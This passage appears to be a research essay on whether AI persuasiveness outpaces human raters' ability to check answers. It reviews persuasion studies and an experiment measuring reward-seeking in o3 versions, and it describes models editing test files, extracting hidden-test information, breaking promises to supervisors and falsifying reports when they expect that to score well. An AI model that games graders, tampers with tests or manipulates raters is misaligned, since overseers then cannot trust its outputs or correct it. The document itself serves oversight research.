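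The researchers should also have all the raters score a hidden set of older answers, without critiques, before and after the experiment. Raters who have watched an opponent criticize hundreds of answers might get better at spotting errors on their own. They might also come to distrust every answer, including the cautious ones that were right, which would mean the opponent had influenced them just as the model could.

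## Capability: whether persuasion grows faster than checking

A firm that wants more influence over its regulator usually has to pay for it, by hiring lobbyists or funding research. A developer may make its model more persuasive without trying to, because a model that knows more and writes better can also argue better. But the same progress can help raters, since a more capable model can point out mistakes they would have missed. Whether raters fall behind depends on whether persuasion improves faster than checking, and researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly.

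### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion. In three of its four experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

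| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

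In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI models averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and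 people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This decay wouldn't protect a rating, because a rater usually scores an answer within minutes of reading it. It suggests that one conversation rarely changes someone's opinion permanently, though the effect has less chance to fade if a rater reads similar answers every day.

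The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The canvassers had to type, and nobody could paste in a prepared reply. People who know their audience or speak to them in person might do better against AI.

### What makes a model persuasive

That study shows how persuasive recent models are, but not how quickly persuasion grows. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The scale of the models' training varied widely, with the largest using more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest.

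Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training for conversation, the figure was 1.8. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

The later stages of training made more difference than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. So a developer can't assume that an updated model is as safe for raters as the last one just because it is no larger.

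The researchers also selected for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This resembles RLHF with belief change in place of approval. The method made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

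Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the other. Selecting replies for persuasion lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. But when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. False claims may therefore be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason people change their minds.

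Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so keeping a model from learning about its raters would remove little of its persuasive power. This doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues' results, because the vulnerable users in their study differed in the behaviour they rewarded, not only in the arguments they responded to.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

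Persuasion can be honest, so a persuasive model is not necessarily manipulative. Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive.

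In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. The researchers used an AI judge to count the tactics, after comparing its judgments with people's.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On investment, both versions also beat the cards, but the instruction to manipulate increased influence only in strengthening beliefs that people already held. On health, the version instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other version strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging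 other people was associated with more.

A developer that counts manipulative phrases would therefore get a poor estimate of how much its model sways people. The experiments tested one model against written cards, not against an older model, so they can't show whether manipulation increases with capability. Akbulut and colleagues also measured changes of mind from any cause, including good arguments. The sums of money were small.

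### Why a rater is not a voter

None of these studies tested raters. A voter deciding whether to support a rail project has no correct answer to check against, and changing her mind may be reasonable. A rater with a reference text is looking for something that is either in the text or not. Her employer can also pay her for accuracy and stop her from talking to the model. So a 13-point change in political opinion doesn't mean that raters would accept 13% more wrong answers.

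The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had these advantages and still accepted many wrong answers. The number of claims could cause trouble here too. If checking one claim takes a minute, checking 37 takes more than half an hour.

A rater can find errors without checking every claim if errors are common. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and around 30% were inaccurate. Checking five at random would turn up at least one bad claim more than 80% of the time. If only one of the 22 were false, the same check would find it 23% of the time, even if the conclusion depended on it. A more accurate model is better for its users, but a rater who relies on spot checks is more likely to miss the errors that remain.

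A developer can limit the length of the answers that raters see, much as courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs. The experiment with slowed-down models suggests that a limit would remove some of the models' persuasive advantage. The limit would also remove explanation that raters need to check a difficult answer.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A more capable model might also become better at predicting what its grader will reward. A model trained by trial and error repeats whatever has scored well before, whereas a reward-seeking model acts on its predictions about its grader, so it could adapt to a new one immediately.

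Ordinary tests can't easily reveal this, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do as its developer intends behave identically when the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers came from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

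1. They choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as whether a program builds a list in one compact line or in a longer loop.
2. They generate thousands of fake articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader prefers compact lines and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want, but never how an AI model responds.
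4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the compact form.

A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, leadership prefers not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, leadership prefers f),

where f is the feature and each rate is the share of programs that have it. If a model always obeys the grader, the gap is 100 − 0 = 100 points. If it always obeys the leadership, the gap is −100, and if it ignores both, the gap is 0.

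The grader's preference needs to conflict with someone else's because, in early trials where the researchers taught models only one party's preference, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. The researchers taught the preferences through training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may infer that it is being tested.

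They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to whoever the documents described. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed in the other two.

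The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

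In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, the gap was again small for the earlier version and large for the later one.

The worrying interpretation is that the later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. If raters reward convincing falsehoods, such a model has a reason to produce them. More hopefully, the table also shows that the later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A reward-seeking model may behave very well under a good grader, but the danger is that its behaviour then depends on the grader being right and on the model believing that it is being graded.

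### How far to trust the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, its results showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

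They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The average grader gap for the compact-line feature rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in that of Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

The method has several weaknesses. It took a lot of adjustment to work, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the fake documents had failed. Training on the documents may change a model in ways nobody intended. The growth in reward-seeking was observed in only one training run, and most of the tasks were short.

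Some readers questioned how far the results apply to released products. One expected safety training to make models favor the developer more, and pointed out that company leadership giving orders about quotation marks is an odd alternative to the grader. This is a fair point about o3, although the released gpt-oss-120b also tended to favor the grader. Another reader wondered whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers agreed that more capable models might not be fooled by them.

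The experiment measured how far a model follows its grader, but not whether it can change a grader. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the comparison with regulators. A firm that studies an inspector's checklist and meets every item on it has not captured the inspector. Reward-seeking gives a model a reason to exploit a rater's mistakes, but these results don't show that it would succeed, or that it would try to alter the rater's standards.

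### What assistance does for raters

The first careful measurements of over-optimised ratings are from 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then declined. When they picked the best of many answers, the larger model's score followed the formula

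gain = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10.

Larger reward models and more data delayed or reduced the decline, so better checking helped. Gao and his co-authors also optimised a language model five times the size of their usual one, and it did not over-optimise more. This is some evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically make the problem worse. But both language models were small by current standards, and the simulated rater never changed and couldn't be persuaded. The experiment measured how far a reward model departs from raters' approval, so it can't show how far that approval departs from the truth.

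Developers can improve the approval itself by giving raters an AI assistant. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People noticed about 50% more flaws with the models' help. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were also better at criticising their own work. In that experiment, then, checking improved faster than the ability to hide mistakes. The models still seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out.

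Later work at OpenAI extended this to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that AI critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. The critics also flagged bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic flagged fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone, and caught a similar number of real ones. This is a good reason to keep people involved, at least while they can still tell a real bug from an invented one.

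In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues estimated how the success rate of oversight changes as the difference in capability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and measured strength with Elo ratings. In this system, which is used in chess, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about 91%. They estimated that, even with a chain of intermediate models to help, oversight of a model 400 points stronger than the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding malicious code and 9.4% in a war game.

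These figures depend heavily on the task, so no single rate describes how oversight scales. The games also gave the overseer few of the resources a developer has, such as repeated trials or time to consult specialists. The researchers measured general capability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which may themselves reward persuasion.

### Tests, proofs and automated research

Some tasks can be checked without a rater's opinion. A developer can run a program on test cases, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Persuasive wording has no effect on either check, so a model can become more persuasive without becoming harder to check on these tasks.

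But the model may find other ways around the test. The cheating models from Redwood learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Developers can protect test files and keep some tests secret, which is easier than protecting a person's judgement. A proof checker is harder to cheat, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

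Automatic scoring might also affect how models behave toward human raters. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on graded outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. If so, a model trained on thousands of automatically scored programs could learn to reason about what its grader rewards, and then do the same with people who score its essays. No experiment has tested whether this habit transfers to human raters.

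Developers also hope to automate the research that improves checking. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would work out how to keep other AI systems doing what people intend. Checking could then improve as fast as AI does, instead of being limited by the growth of human expertise. An automated researcher would probably work best where its results are easy to score. If a developer plants 100 faults in a model, it can count how many the researcher's new method finds. A claim that the method will also work on a far more capable model is harder to score, and a persuasive automated researcher could mislead the people who judge that claim.

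A strong model may be able to learn the right lesson from a weaker supervisor's flawed ratings. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. But when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the difference between the weak supervisor's ability and its own full ability. Reward models do this same task, so the finding gives developers little reason to stop improving the ratings.

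### When both improve at different rates

Suppose that x is a model's ability to make wrong answers convincing, minus its raters' ability to see through them with whatever assistance they have. Let the chance that a rater accepts a wrong answer be

1 / (1 + e^−x).

This is the same curve that developers use to fit reward models. If x starts at −1, raters accept 27% of wrong answers. Suppose also that each new generation of models adds 0.5 to the ability to convince. (All these numbers are invented.)

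| Generation | Checking improves by 0.3 each time | Checking improves by 0.7 each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27% | 27% |
| 5th | 50% | 12% |
| 10th | 73% | 5% |

Raters get better in both columns, but they accept fewer wrong answers only in the second. In the first, x rises by 0.2 a generation. If raters accept 60% of honest answers, as in the earlier examples, they accept misleading answers more often than honest ones from the eighth generation on, and training favours the misleading ones.

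A single improvement delays this but doesn't prevent it. If giving raters an extra hour adds 1 to their ability, the error returns to its earlier level after five generations. To prevent it, checking has to keep improving at least as fast as persuasion. An AI assistant can provide continuing improvement because it gets better along with the models. If the assistant's help grows 80% as fast as persuasion, it adds 0.4 a generation, and the remaining 0.1 has to come from elsewhere, such as better tests or better-qualified raters.

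More capable models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a model's share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 10% over the five generations in which raters go from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 50%. Wrong answers that raters accept would then fall from about 11% of all answers to 5%. People who take the hopeful view could fairly call this progress for most users, but the remaining errors would be concentrated on the hardest questions, where people have the most trouble finding the truth some other way.

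### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published how often raters with AI assistance accept wrong answers, measured the same way across successive generations of models. That figure would settle which column is closer to the truth. The persuasion studies measured changes in opinion, the reward-seeking study measured responses to beliefs about a grader, and the studies of AI critics mostly counted the flaws people found.

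A developer that has kept its older models could measure this now with the same kind of blind test as for successive rounds of training, using wrong answers from, say, five generations of models. One group of raters would work alone, another would use an assistant from the same generation as the answer, and a third would use the oldest assistant throughout. If the first group's error rises while the second group's stays level, assistance is keeping pace. The third group would show how much of that depends on updating the assistant. With about 350 judgements for each combination of group and generation, as in the test of opponents, the test would need roughly 5,250 in all.

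Newer models get fewer of the old questions wrong, and their remaining errors come from harder questions, so raters might catch a smaller share of the errors for that reason alone. The developer could hold the questions constant by having every model argue for the same wrong answers. But this would measure how well each model can mislead when told to, which may be very different from how often it misleads in ordinary use. A developer would want both figures, along with the share of correct answers that raters reject.
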